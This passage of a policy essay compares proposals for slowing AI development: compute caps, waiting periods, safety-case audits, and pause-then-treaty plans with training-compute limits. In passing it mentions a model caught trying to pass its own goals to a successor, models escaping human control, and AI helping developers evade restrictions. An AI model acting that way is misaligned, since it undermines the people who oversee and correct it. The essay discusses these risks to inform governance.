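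They then used OpenAI's projections, in which the growth of compute slows after about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggested. These dates already look too late, because if the 27-hour task length METR reported in November 2026 doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a working month of about 167 hours in roughly nine and a half months.

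The relationship may hold even if the dates are wrong, and it has different implications for each rule. If AI researchers make no difference to progress, a waiting period gains nothing. A cap that cuts research compute from 64 to 15 percent of the total eventually sets progress back by about 15 months, the time total compute takes to grow enough to offset the cut. This is close to Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The benefits of a compute cap therefore depend less on whether AI is about to transform research than those of a waiting period do.

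In this model, a one-time cut in compute gains a fixed amount of time, while slower growth in compute gains more time every year. Governments that wanted a takeoff lasting decades would therefore probably have to limit how many new chips companies buy, as well as how they use them.

### Requirements to prove safety first

Another approach ties the speed of development to its danger. A company writes a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control, and outside auditors examine it. If they find it unconvincing, the company stops development until it has answered their objections. The delay could be years or nothing, depending on the auditors, so this approach has no useful median to compare with the others.

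Lifland and colleagues think a good version of this regime would be the best option in the long run, because it rewards companies for making AI safer as well as for slowing down. If a company caught a model trying to pass on its own goals to a successor, it would have to withdraw the model. Under a compute cap, it could keep using the model as long as it stayed within the cap.

They illustrate the idea with a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. For comparison, American regulators allow an aircraft no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. With three companies and an 18-month takeoff, a 1 percent limit would permit a total risk of about 42 percent, compared with the 75 percent that Lifland and colleagues use as an example of the risk at full speed. If takeoff lasted 30 months under the same limit, the permitted total would rise to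 about 60 percent, so regulators would have to lower the limit as they slowed development.

Westover doubts that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to approve, and they might approve dangerous models or treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. He adds that a rule about using models does not prevent anyone from stealing them, or the methods behind them, before the company has to stop.

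A safety requirement may not slow a company until it is close to a dangerous capability, which might be too late to arrange an agreement with China. Stopping earlier, at some sacrifice, would show other governments that the United States was serious.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral promise to pause suggests that companies will not keep to a demanding safety requirement when their competitors don't. Such a requirement could also benefit a rival country more than a waiting period would, because nobody would know in advance how long the resulting pause would last.

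### How much time one country has

Amodei has said that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. In their model, the longer waiting period gains about four months, and regulators would have to extend it considerably or add other limits to gain a full year.

The American lead may allow only a short slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at four to eight months but think China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from them. A 60- to 90-day waiting period would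 fit within either estimate, but a 15 percent cap might use up the whole lead.

Governments also can't simply add together the delays from a compute cap and a waiting period. A waiting period gains time because models improve while companies wait, so a wait of the same length gains less if a compute cap has already slowed that improvement.

Lifland and colleagues favor slowing US AI development even without an agreement, since the United States could speed up again if China came too close. They argue that a slowdown could lengthen the US lead if companies used it to protect their models from theft, which a compute cap alone would not make them do.

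Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is enough. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. A domestic law and some help from China's dependence on American models might almost be enough if alignment requires two more years of careful work, but only an international agreement could provide ten. Amodei says little about such agreements in his essay.

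### A pause followed by a treaty

The AI Futures Project would start with a pause. Lifland wants the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to build superintelligence anyway, the United States would fall back on Plan B, in which American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing while the government tried to slow China down.

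Its preferred agreement is Plan A, which it set out in the scenario *AI 2040*. Countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and under close inspection. Lifland and colleagues write that governments would, among other measures, make all AI research public and modify chips so that they could run existing models but not train new ones. Stopping capabilities research would leave many chips free for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, so each side would also be able to destroy the other's compute.

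Plan S, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would stop progress toward superintelligence altogether until researchers knew how to build it safely, potentially for decades. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits on the number of calculations used to train a model:

| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed |
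| 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the upper limit. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could go on using existing models.

Limits on training compute would become less effective as algorithms improved. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, a training run at the upper limit would achieve after five years what would take more than 500 times as much compute today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, and enforce the ban with interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to verify, because a few researchers are much easier to hide than a data center.

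In 2025 they believed the plan was technically sufficient, but acknowledged that there was no political will for it and that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also accepted that it would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and create some risk of authoritarian control. An agreement between only the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up, so the two countries would have to persuade or pressure the rest of the world to join.

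### The costs of restraint

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks a pause would be a blunder because companies might resume from a worse position. He supports pacing but thinks limits on compute are fairly easy to cheat, so he would combine them with safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. If AI frightens politicians before anyone has designed a good rule, he expects them to shut down a company or two or ban new models. Developers who dislike regulation may therefore prefer a moderate rule now to a much harsher one later.

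Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to slow AI if necessary. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he is relatively hopeful about domestic regulation, a standard way to solve problems that companies cannot solve separately. He worries more about international agreements, because an authority strong enough to stop AI everywhere would hold a great deal of power, and a badly designed agreement could help authoritarian governments. Any compute outside the agreement's control also becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve.

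Carlsmith also distinguishes stopping AI development from deciding when it may continue. An agreement that only stops development is simpler, but a pause achieves little without safety research, and somebody eventually has to judge whether the next system is safe. Countries might have to share their algorithms to make that judgment together, and they could find that harder to accept than the pause itself.

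IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that regulators prepare for a slowdown without starting one. They would decide which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, regulators would encourage it to move resources to safety or to new uses of existing AI. This avoids the drawbacks of a slowdown if the danger never appears, but it relies on measuring the danger in time.

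Katja Grace thinks people worry too much about these costs. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from regulating AI too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and that a society that stopped would be unlikely to forget to start again. Her argument is strong if the alternative is a substantial chance of extinction, but weaker if stopping one country mainly lets a less careful one take the lead, because the delay may then not reduce that chance.

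Restrictions on AI training may achieve less if governments wait for more certainty before imposing them. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that aggressive restrictions could gain at least a year if governments imposed them early enough, and that governments could use the time to develop better verification methods. The paper doesn't predict the same gain for restrictions that begin during an intelligence explosion, when AI could help developers get around them.
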